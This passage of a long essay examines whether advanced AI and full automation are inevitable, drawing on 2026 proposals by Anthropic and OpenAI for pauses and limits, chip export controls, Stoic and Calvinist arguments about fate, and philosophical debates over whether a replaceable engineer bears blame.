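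Amodei also wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve later ones. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has chosen a 14-day wait for itself, with an exception for safety research, but reports differ on whether this rule is already in force or still a planned trial.

Suppose one model takes 120 days to build its successor, which takes 60 days to build the next, which takes 30, and so on. Any number of generations could then arrive within 240 days. If each model must wait 60 days before it starts building, only one successor arrives in that time, on day 180, and the second arrives on day 300. However fast the models become, a 60-day wait allows about six generations a year and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26. If only large improvements triggered the wait, a developer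 might get around such a law by making many small ones.

The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation. The others would require companies to assess risks before training a model and before selling it, submit to outside testing, give evaluators the same access as employees, and improve their safeguards before exceeding set capability levels. The government could block the training or use of a model that exceeded those levels. These rules would cover unreleased models such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which its developer kept after shelving it.

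OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and let society relax the limits as safety techniques improve. Altman admitted that this was not a natural position for him, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text, where lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

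Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Perplexity is also hard to compare between laboratories, as OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged, and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A shared limit won't reassure rivals much if they can't tell whether someone is cheating. Amodei's plan handles verification better because government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing, but it needs an act of Congress.

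Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of some regulation, but Trump could veto it.

### Why the pauses may not last

While some companies paused, the industry kept releasing better models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In *Страх от загуба на контрол*, the Bulgarian news site Actualno notes that Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI both say they aim to moderate the pace of such work rather than stop it. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has since paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

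If open-weight models still trail the best ones by only a few months, as they did in 2025, a short pause by the leading developers would give everyone else time to catch up. A longer pause would need to cover open-weight developers too.

Financial pressure may also increase. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, according to UA.News, so it now has many more investors who expect a return. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already questioned whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race, and objected to letting the companies with the most to gain decide how fast to go. Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

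Governments could slow AI development, but the US government, the most important one, doesn't want to. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying "whoever wins AI wins". InfoCom adds that Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Romero concludes that a slowdown probably won't happen, even though the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support for one.

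That may be a good forecast, but it isn't evidence that technology follows a course of its own. One politician refused, for reasons that many executives in the industry did not find convincing, and his successor may decide differently. The refusal also weakens the usual picture of a race, in which governments would like to restrain companies but the market won't let them. Here the companies asked for limits and the government declined. (Some of them may have expected it to.)

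No group of rivals has yet taken a long, verified pause together, so the events of 2026 can't show whether lasting restraint is possible. Some companies resumed work, but this doesn't show that restraint is impossible, because they had no agreement that might have made a longer pause worthwhile.

### Chips and data centres

A few governments could enforce a slowdown through the supply of computing power. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Most advanced AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. The data centres that train leading models are also hard to hide. They usually use hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and their cooling equipment and power connections show up in satellite images.

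The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. In January, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in its ability to mass-produce such chips (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He had argued in 2025 that well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of that lead to work on safety.

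A country that leads in AI can delay its own progress by no more than the length of its lead without falling behind. Suppose it is a year ahead and then works at half speed while its rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after two years, at a point the leader would otherwise have reached a year earlier. Working at a different speed changes how long the rival takes to catch up, but not the maximum delay. If the American lead is six to twelve months, it isn't long enough to provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants, so the United States would have to widen its lead or persuade China to slow down as well. This calculation is a little too pessimistic, though, because Chinese developers learn from American models and might slow down too if there were fewer new ones to learn from.

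In November, Amodei proposed ways to widen the lead. He wants the United States to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to cut off Chinese customers who rent computing power in foreign data centres. He also wants companies to protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. The list is long because there are many ways around a ban on selling chips. Better algorithms weaken the controls further, and losing access to foreign chips gives China a strong reason to develop its own.

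Controls on a country also make it harder to reach an agreement with it. Amodei wants export controls and cooperation with China on safety, and he may be right that the United States needs both. But the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that Romero quotes, called his September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to distrust the Baruch Plan for atomic energy.

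Even so, the concentration of chipmaking counts against the fourth claim if the "nobody" in it includes states. A few governments acting together could probably slow the largest training runs for some years, even if the companies objected. They would need to act before smaller sites, better algorithms and Chinese chip factories made the chips less of a bottleneck. So far the United States has used its control over chips to slow China, not its own companies.

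## If the future is fixed, is there any point in choosing?

A government that believed full automation was inevitable might see no point in using its control over chips. Greek philosophers called this kind of reasoning the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

### The Idle Argument

Cicero explains the argument in *On Fate* (44 BC), using the example of a sick person. In the Logic Museum's text of the book, it runs roughly like this:

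1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

If a fixed future made choosing to act pointless, it would make choosing to stay in bed equally pointless. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed that fate determines every event, but he rejected the fatalist conclusion that our actions make no difference. He distinguished simple outcomes, which happen whatever anyone does, from conjoined ones, which depend on something else happening too. The wrestler Milo may be fated to wrestle at Olympia, for example, but he still needs an opponent. Similarly, a patient may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover as a result. Chrysippus called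 such events co-fated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains that a recovery can be certain even if the patient would have died without treatment.

Cicero's example of a simple outcome is that Socrates will die on a particular day. *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* (O'Keefe 2024) calls this a bad example, because the date depended on what Socrates did. His friends offered to smuggle him out of prison, and he refused. Only his eventual death was certain whatever he did. Someone could similarly hold that AI is certain to arrive but that the date depends on people's decisions.

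AI forecasts are mostly about outcomes that depend on what people do. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that governments won't agree to limit automation. Full automation has a 95% chance of arriving by 2060 without a limit and a 30% chance with one, so the overall forecast is 82%. An official who concluded from that figure that a limit would achieve little would be wrong, because a limit would cut the chance to 30%. If the forecaster became 99% sure that governments wouldn't agree to a limit, the forecast would rise to about 94%, even though a limit would be just as effective.

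The official can't treat the forecast as a reason to do nothing either, since part of it is a guess about what she and her colleagues will decide. A determinist can still argue that competition would defeat any limit, so the 30% should be close to 95%. But that claim about how well limits work needs its own evidence.

Whether an outcome is simple also depends on who is choosing. AI's eventual arrival may be close to a simple outcome for one engineer, but probably not for an alliance of the governments that control the chip supply.

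### Can anyone predict the course of history?

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought nobody could make such forecasts in the first place. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked historicism, his name for the belief that social scientists can discover the laws of historical development and use them to foretell its next stages. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his preface, in which he admits that his earlier arguments had shown only that historicism was a poor method. He now claimed to have refuted it:

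1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper defended the middle step by arguing that we can't know today what we will only discover tomorrow. This is hard to deny when it comes to the content of a discovery, because anyone who had fully described the transformer in 1990 would have invented it.

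But people can sometimes predict that engineers will solve a problem without knowing how. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. He later changed this to every two years, and the revised trend lasted for decades, although he couldn't have described most of the inventions that sustained it. (Chipmakers also planned around his forecast, which may have helped it come true.)

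Other broad forecasts have failed. Also in 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. His forecast was nearly the same as Mechanize's, and its date was wrong by decades.

Popper explained such failures by arguing that a trend is not a law. A population may grow for centuries and then stop growing when the conditions that made it grow disappear. He accepted conditional predictions, such as that a tax will reduce sales if nothing else changes. Mises Wire mentions a defence of Marx along these lines, the claim that Marx described tendencies and never said they were inevitable.

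The founders of Mechanize could use the same defence and say that firms will automate all work if competition continues and nobody changes the incentives. Popper's argument wouldn't refute that prediction, but whether somebody will change the incentives would remain an open question. His argument is strongest against the claims that technologies come in a fixed order and take a fixed form, because forecasting those requires knowing which ideas will come first and what they will look like. It is much weaker against the claim that people will eventually build machines able to do every job.

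### Why recruit people for the inevitable?

Drago thinks the determinists' own behaviour shows that they don't truly believe their cause is inevitable, because if they did, they wouldn't need to do anything about it. Marx said that revolution was a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to start one, and Calvin kept preaching even though he said that God had already chosen the saved. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by asking "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" and announcing that they are hiring software engineers.

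Marx may not be a good example. *The Communist Manifesto*, which he wrote with Friedrich Engels, does call the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat "equally inevitable" (quoted in Socialist Studies' *Historical Inevitability*, 2024). But Gasper, in *Is Marxism deterministic?*, dismisses this as a rhetorical flourish, noting that a few pages earlier Marx and Engels say the class struggle can also end in "the common ruin of the contending classes".

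Many later Marxists believed that socialism was inevitable, so they had to explain why anyone should work for it. One of them was the Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov. *What is living and what is dead in the marxist theory* credits him above all with popularising the view that productive forces drive history. In his essay "On the Role of the Individual in History" (1898), he imagines an event that will happen once a certain sum of circumstances, *S*, exists. A forecaster expects *S* to exist by time *T*. A man who wants the event to happen hears the forecast, is delighted, and goes to sleep until then.

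But *S* included the man's own work, *a*. If he sleeps instead of working, the circumstances at time *T* add up only to *S* − *a*. If somebody equally able takes his place, the event still happens on time. Otherwise it may happen later, less fully, or not at all.

Critics had joked that forming a party to bring about socialism was like forming one to bring about an eclipse of the moon. Plekhanov replied that human effort isn't among the causes of an eclipse. He admitted that even if it were, people convinced the eclipse would happen without them would have no reason to join.

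G. A. Cohen, whom Left Voice describes as largely responsible for Analytical Marxism, gave an answer close to Chrysippus's. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) cites a footnote in his 1978 book on Marx's theory of history, where he says that if the revolution is inevitable, it is because of what rational people will do, not in spite of it. He returned to the problem in "Historical Inevitability and Human Agency in Marxism" (1986). On this view, asking why workers should bother to revolt is like asking why a much stronger army should bother to fight, when it is certain to win only because it is certain to fight.

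This is a better explanation of why the army fights than of why any particular soldier should. If enough others will fight anyway, he could stay at home and his side would still win, which is the case Plekhanov had conceded. In the preface to *Capital*, Marx suggested one reason to take part. He wrote that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". A soldier who makes an inevitable victory quicker or less bloody has still done something worthwhile.

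Drago's objection therefore doesn't show that Mechanize's founders are insincere. They can believe that full automation is certain and still recruit engineers because they want it sooner. They may also want to be the ones who profit from it.

Part of the objection still holds, though. A recruiter who tells engineers that they can hasten automation has to accept that those who turn the job down will delay it. Suppose a thousand engineers bring full automation forward by five years, an average of just under two days each. If automation would save as many lives as the founders expect, two days are a good reason to join. An engineer who thinks it would be a disaster has an equally good reason to stay away, whatever one thinks about blame. The founders' recruiting is also hard to reconcile with their fatalist wording, unless "roughly" allows for one engineer's work to matter.

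### Predestination and hard work

Calvin explained that God uses preaching to bring the chosen to faith, and that since no preacher knows who they are, he should preach to everyone. In Chrysippus's terms, the sermon and the conversion are co-fated. Wanting the outcome sooner can't explain Calvin's preaching, because on his doctrine nobody can earn salvation or hasten it.

Calvin discussed a version of the Idle Argument in his main work, the *Institutes of the Christian Religion*. Some people said that medicine and precautions were useless if God had already fixed the day of a person's death. Calvin replied that the God who set limits to our lives also entrusted us with looking after them and gave us the means to do it. So Calvin acted consistently with his beliefs, and the comparison supports the founders more than it supports Drago.

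In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), the sociologist Max Weber asked why ordinary believers worked so hard when they couldn't affect their salvation. He thought predestination logically led to fatalism but psychologically had the opposite effect. Calvinists were desperate to know whether God had chosen them. Their pastors told them that they had a duty to believe he had, and that tireless work in their occupation was the best way to overcome doubt. They therefore worked to relieve their fear of damnation. Since their faith also discouraged luxury, they saved and invested what they earned.

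The evidence for Weber's wider theory, that this helped to create modern capitalism, is mixed. The economist Davide Cantoni used data on 272 cities in the German lands from 1300 to 1900 and found that Protestant cities did not grow faster than Catholic ones. But most German Protestants were Lutherans, so his study is only a weak test of the effects of belief in predestination.

The believers' reasoning resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

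If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. But the money is already in the box or it isn't, and either way taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. The hard-working Calvinist is like someone who takes one box, because she gives up an easier life for evidence that God has chosen to save her, even though her work can't change his choice.

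People do sometimes act this way. In 1984 the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked 38 students to hold an arm in very cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then told some of the students that people with healthy hearts could stand the cold for longer after exercise, and told the others the reverse. When the students repeated the test after exercising, 27 of them changed their times in the direction that would indicate a healthy heart, even though doing so wouldn't make their hearts any healthier. Only nine admitted trying to change their times.

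Engineers at Mechanize are in a different position, because their work helps bring about automation. Newcomb's problem is more relevant to rival AI companies that think alike. If one company's executives decide to pause, that may be evidence that similar executives elsewhere are doing the same, even if neither group influences the other. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company that reasoned this way would pause if it thought there was more than a two-thirds chance that its rival would make the same choice, while a company that considered only the effects of its choice would still race. Real companies may not be similar enough for this to matter much, but anyone who thinks the same incentives lead every company to the same decision has to take the possibility seriously.

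### Blame under a decree

The word "technocalvinism" is least accurate about blame, because Calvin didn't think predestination excused anyone. He believed that God had decreed Adam's fall and everyone's fate after it, but he wrote in the *Institutes* that man "falls by his own fault". He argued that thieves and murderers carry out God's plan but remain guilty because they act from malice. He compared this to a corpse rotting in the sun, where the heat brings out the stench but the corpse is its source.

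According to Cicero, Chrysippus's opponents argued that if fate causes our desires, and our desires cause our actions, then praise, blame, honours and punishments are unjust. Chrysippus answered that someone who pushes a roller starts it moving, but it keeps rolling because it is round. In the same way, outside events prompt our decisions, but our own character determines how we respond. Two companies under the same commercial pressure may respond differently, just as a roller and a cube move differently when pushed.

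Replies of this kind did not satisfy the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin. In "Historical Inevitability", a lecture he gave in 1953 and published the next year, he argued that if people's choices were fully determined, blaming them for a crime would make no more sense than blaming them for the colour of their eyes. A serious determinist, he thought, would have to give up most of the language we use to judge each other. He believed that nobody really lives as though determinism were true, though he didn't claim to have shown that it was false. He also suspected that people like to talk about impersonal forces partly because it relieves them of responsibility. Drago makes much the same complaint about San Francisco.

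The philosopher Ernest Nagel replied in 1960 that such arguments against historical inevitability were mistaken. *Ernest Nagel, Determinism In History* quotes him warning against halting research into the causes of human behaviour, because knowing them frees people from illusions. He was right that we can look for the causes of an action without first deciding whether anyone is to blame for it.

Even if Berlin was right about what determinism implies, his argument wouldn't excuse only the builders of AI. It would rule out praise as well as blame, so Mechanize's founders could claim no credit for hastening cures and couldn't blame politicians who delayed those cures by banning AI. Excusing the builders alone would require a reason that applies to them and not to the people who obstruct them.

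### What a fixed end point leaves open

The Stoics compared a person under fate to a dog tied to a cart. If the dog is willing, it trots behind, and if it isn't, the cart drags it to the same place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chrysippus probably didn't mean that we choose how we travel but not where, since he believed that fate determines both. But the comparison is a good illustration of the view that AI's arrival is fixed and much else is not.

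Timing is the easiest part of the future to argue is still open to choice, because Mechanize's founders agree that people can affect it. They treat delay as a minor exception to inevitability, but it may be a large one. If every generation puts a technology off until the next, it never arrives. A determinist therefore has to show that delays have a limit, not just that people will eventually want the technology.

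How automation happens could matter as much as when. According to *Water Above the Ocean*, Britain's colonies were always going to become independent, because a distant empire cost too much to run. But the United States broke away quickly, while Canada and Australia gained power gradually. When India became independent, millions of people were displaced and hundreds of thousands died. The essay argues that these different routes still affect the countries today, and that speeding up AI gives society less time to prepare. By the same reasoning, a country that automated all its work after twenty years of retraining and new safeguards could end up very different from one that did so after a financial crash.

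Distribution is open in a different sense, because machines that do all the work could belong to every citizen equally or to ten families. The founders expect most people to live partly on welfare, so they are relying on governments to choose to pay it. If incentives are strong enough to determine what people build, they might also determine who benefits, as Drago fears. But someone who trusts politics to share the wealth has less reason to think that politics can't influence the technology that creates it.

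So even if the end point is certain, people can still have a good deal of choice over all three, though perhaps not for long, since workers may lose their bargaining power and the industry may gain momentum. Someone who believes full automation is coming has more reason to make these decisions early than someone who doubts it.

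## If someone else would build it, is the builder to blame?

An engineer can accept that people still have choices about AI but think that her own choice makes no difference, because if she turned down a job at an AI company, somebody else would take it. This replaceability argument depends on the factual claim that her replacement would do the work just as well and just as soon, and on the moral claim that people are to blame only for harm that wouldn't have happened without them.

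### "The normal excuse"

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks, applied the argument to himself when he left Google in 2023. He told the *New York Times* it was hard to see how to stop bad actors from misusing AI. According to Fortune (2023), he regretted his life's work but consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

A commenter in *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replied that Hinton is one of the few people who can't say someone else would have done it. That is a little harsh, because somebody else probably would have done the work eventually. Several people developed backpropagation independently, and a Swiss laboratory won image-recognition contests with neural networks on graphics chips in 2011, a year before Hinton and his students succeeded with AlexNet. But Hinton persisted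 with neural networks through long periods when most of the field ignored them, and without him the breakthrough might have come years later.

Nuclear physicists had used the same excuse. Hans Bethe at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, but later explained that he joined partly because someone else would have done the work and partly because he hoped to argue for disarmament from the inside. Joseph Rotblat, by contrast, left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb. His colleagues finished theirs the next summer, and his departure had no visible effect on it, as the replaceability argument predicts. But he campaigned against nuclear weapons for much of the rest of his life, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for it.

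### A job in a weapons laboratory

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who has small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague offers to get him work researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job would otherwise go to a man with no scruples, who would pursue the research more eagerly.

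If only results matter, George should obviously accept the job, since his family gets an income and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams expected many readers to doubt that this is the right answer. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If George must drop his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans make it useful to do so, he loses his integrity.

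On this view, an engineer who thinks her company's project is wrong has a reason to leave even if someone else would replace her. Williams also raises a difficulty for people who join AI companies to make them safer, because they give the same reason as George's colleague, that a careful researcher is better than a careless one. He shows that they may be acting against their own convictions, though not that they are wrong to join. His objection doesn't apply to an engineer who believes in full automation, since the work doesn't conflict with her convictions.

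The philosopher Jonathan Glover was less willing to disregard consequences. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), he examined the weapons scientist's excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. If the excuse is good, he wrote, it is hard to think of a wicked act it wouldn't cover, because someone will always take a job as a hired killer or a torturer. But he thought the excuse was hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

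One popular reply is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Glover thought this reply failed, for a reason he took from the philosopher David Lyons. The question is fair only if it describes the scientist's situation fully, so we have to ask what would happen if every qualified biologist took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. The answer is that nothing would change, which is what the scientist had already said.

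Glover gave more weight to the side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses can look for useful work instead, whereas his replacement, had he needed another job, might not have cared whether it was useful. Refusing on principle may also slightly change what colleagues think of the work, and it lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Rotblat did all of this. Glover also warned against taking the job and secretly working slowly, because someone who lies at work every day may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

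These considerations apply more strongly to most AI engineers than to George, because they can usually find other well-paid work. But Glover admitted that side effects aren't always decisive. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting the job.

Glover thought the scientist should accept in such a case. He criticized the alternative, which he named after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who had said that a brave person may have to let lies rule the world but need not help them do so. Glover objected that other people may suffer when we refuse to take part in a wrong. He also thought we often confuse judging people with judging what they do. In another of Williams's examples, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, but will release nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Glover could admire a visitor who couldn't bring himself to fire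 and still think he had chosen wrongly.

The same distinction also means that an engineer's decision might leave the world no worse yet still count against her if she cared only about the salary. Glover acknowledged the worry that most people tend to favour themselves and would therefore misuse arguments that their actions make no difference. One answer he considered, summarised in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), is to keep such reasoning secret. A simpler precaution is to be suspicious of the replaceability argument when it supports taking the job that pays best.

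### Harm that people do together

Derek Parfit attacked the moral half of the argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If people are to blame only for harm that wouldn't have happened without them, neither shooter is to blame for his death, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

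So "they would have done it without me" is not a complete defence for an engineer if everyone on her team can say it. But her case differs from the shooters' in that both of them fired, whereas the people who would have replaced her have done nothing. Parfit held responsible the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If enough replacements are available, the team that built the AI couldn't have prevented the harm by resigning, so his principle doesn't clearly apply to them. Williams's view is easier to apply here, because it holds that people are answerable for what they do whether or not someone else was ready to do it.

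Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends the idea that individual consequences are what matter, and denies that they are zero. His main example is buying a chicken. A butcher doesn't notice each sale, but he orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer therefore has a 24 in 25 chance of making no difference and a 1 in 25 chance of causing farmers to raise and kill 25 more birds. On average, that comes to one chicken per purchase. In general, if *n* people together cause harm *B* and gain a smaller benefit *g*, and one unknown act among them triggers all the harm, the expected value of each act is

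(*g* − *B*)/*n*

This is negative, so each person has a reason not to act. Similarly, an engineer whose work probably won't affect when a model is finished may still have a small chance of making that happen months earlier.

Critics have questioned both the odds and the assumption that there is always a trigger. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) argues against the expected-consequences reasoning that Kagan and others rely on. Supply chains have slack, so one fewer sale may only mean that a shop throws away one more chicken, and the chance of changing an order could be far below 1 in 25. AI companies have slack too. If a training run can't start until a shipment of chips arrives in March, an engineer who finishes her code in January instead of February doesn't make the run start any sooner. In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky argued that some harms build up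 so gradually that no single act need trigger them.

Kagan also rejects giving everybody an equal share of the credit for a result, using a counterexample from Parfit. Five people save 25 lives, though four of them could have done it. If the fifth person left to save somebody else, 26 people would live instead of 25. Yet equal shares would favor staying, because she would be credited with five lives if she stayed and only one if she left. So if a thousand engineers bring full automation forward by five years, it doesn't follow that each one brings it forward by about two days. Some may have no effect, while a few may have a very large one.

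Kagan's argument is about small contributions, not replacement. If one of his customers doesn't buy a chicken, no one else buys it instead. To estimate an engineer's effect, we have to compare her with the person who would otherwise get the job, and consider what he does if she takes it. If he joins another AI company, the field still gains an engineer. When talent is scarce, as Drago says it is in AI, the runner-up will probably be hired for a similar job. Replaceability is therefore a better excuse in a crowded profession than in one where companies compete for staff.

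### Hastening the inevitable

Barnett and colleagues want to recruit engineers who will hasten full automation. Someone who joins for that reason can't also use the replaceability argument. If she is perfectly replaceable, she hastens nothing and deserves no credit for the lives that earlier cures would save. If she does bring automation sooner, she is responsible for all the consequences of the earlier date, good and bad. *Water Above the Ocean* makes this point against the founders. It accepts that people will die because of delay, and expresses worry about the children among them, but says that people who speed AI up shouldn't pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity".

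Changing the arrival of advanced AI by even one day could affect many lives. Estimates of how many people die each day range from about 150,000 in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter whose author wants AI development to go a lot slower, to 170,000 in a paper by Nick Bostrom. If the figure is 160,000 and advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths from the day it arrived, building it one day sooner would save 80,000 lives. But if hurrying added 1 in 100,000 to the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, it would also cause 80,000 deaths on average, cancelling the gain.

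| AI arrives earlier by | Lives saved | Rise in the risk of extinction that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 80,000 | 0.001 percentage points |
| 1 year | 29 million | 0.37 percentage points |
| 10 years | 292 million | 3.7 percentage points |

All the inputs are assumptions. Nobody knows whether AI would prevent half of all deaths, and it certainly wouldn't do so on its first day. The calculation counts every death equally, although most people who die on a given day are old. If those saved gained ten years each, while the average person lost forty years to extinction, a rise in extinction risk of only one in 400,000 would cancel a day's gain. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who would never be born if humanity died out.

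Even so, it shows that the most important question is how much the risk depends on when AI is built. On these assumptions, someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone should still want it sooner if waiting wouldn't make it safer, while someone who puts the chance at only 1% should accept a year's delay if that would halve the risk.

Barnett's defence of acceleration is strongest here. He doesn't believe that pausing AI would meaningfully reduce the chance of a violent AI takeover. If he is right, the last column of the table hardly matters, and people die needlessly every day AI is delayed. He also considers the risk small enough to accept even if a pause would reduce it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he describes the benefits as "commensurate with the downside potential of existential risks", and rejects the argument that curing ageing matters little because its effects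 are short-term.

Barnett also disputes the usual argument that losing all future generations would make human extinction incomparably worse than the deaths of everyone alive. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilization, but AI systems that replaced humanity might continue it. He accepts that everyone's death would be a disaster, but he thinks people who make this argument about AI are mostly favouring their own species, unless they can show that AI lives would be worth less. Critics reply that he hasn't shown AI lives would be worth as much, and that people are entitled to care about human values in particular.

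Someone can reject that last argument and still accept the rest of Barnett's case, which doesn't rely on replaceability. He says working faster saves lives, so he has to defend the claim that it adds little risk. Others in the industry, including Amodei, dispute that claim.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a more detailed argument for moving fairly quickly. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his example, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would extend that to 1,400 by keeping their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

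That figure compares launching now with never launching, a choice that no engineer faces. Bostrom's timing models are more relevant. In them, safety research gradually reduces the risk while people continue to die of other causes. The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Little delay is worthwhile if safety improves either very fast or hardly at all. Under many of his assumptions, the best strategy is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

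These results also count only people who already exist. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he might benefit from life extension sooner than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

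Being partly replaceable reduces these stakes for the engineer but doesn't remove them. Suppose she would bring AI forward by two days compared with leaving her job empty, but her replacement would achieve 90% as much. She then brings it forward by about five hours. On the assumptions above, that is worth 16,000 lives if going faster adds no risk, but it does more harm than good if it raises the risk of extinction by more than one in 500,000. No one could measure such a small change in risk, so she has to judge whether the whole project should go faster.

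### One engineer or all of them

Even if each engineer is replaceable, engineers as a group may not be. Suppose that full automation needs 1,000 engineers and that 5,000 qualified people are willing to do the work. If one refuses, 4,999 remain. But if 4,001 refuse, the project is one person short, even though each of them could truthfully have said that refusing alone would achieve nothing.

Kagan points out that it isn't clear what a duty that falls on a whole group requires of each member. If hardly anyone else is going to refuse the work, an engineer who does may give up her salary and achieve only the side effects Glover described. One way around this is a pledge that takes effect only when 4,000 others have signed it. Signers risk little if the pledge fails, and nobody has to refuse alone. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 also acted collectively, asking the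 whole field to stop instead of quietly leaving it.

AI engineers would find it harder to organise a refusal, since high salaries would attract replacements and a pledge signed only by American engineers might move jobs abroad. But these obstacles don't show that a group is as powerless as each of its members.

A group that can delay AI is also responsible for the delay. If the engineers held back full automation for five years, then on the same assumptions, about 146 million people whom AI could have saved would die. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be justified only if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 1.8 percentage points.

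## Does belief in inevitability help to bring it about?

An engineer deciding whether to sign a mass pledge to refuse AI work has to guess whether thousands of others would sign too. If she believes AI is coming whatever anyone does, she won't sign, and neither will others who believe the same. The pledge then fails, which seems to confirm their belief.

Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discoveries, named this pattern in "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" (1948). He imagined a sound bank in 1932 that is rumoured to be about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. In Merton's definition, the belief has to be false at first and become true because people act on it, so a rumour about a bank that was already insolvent wouldn't count. Calling AI's inevitability a self-fulfilling prophecy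 therefore implies that AI wasn't inevitable until people believed it was.

Whether belief can have this effect depends on the incentives. If each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, expectations make no difference. But in the earlier two-player game with an expected loss of 2 for racing alone, each side should pause only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to pause. Two rivals who both put that chance at 40% will race, as each feared the other would, while two with the same incentives who put it at 60% will both pause.

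### Moore's law as a shared timetable

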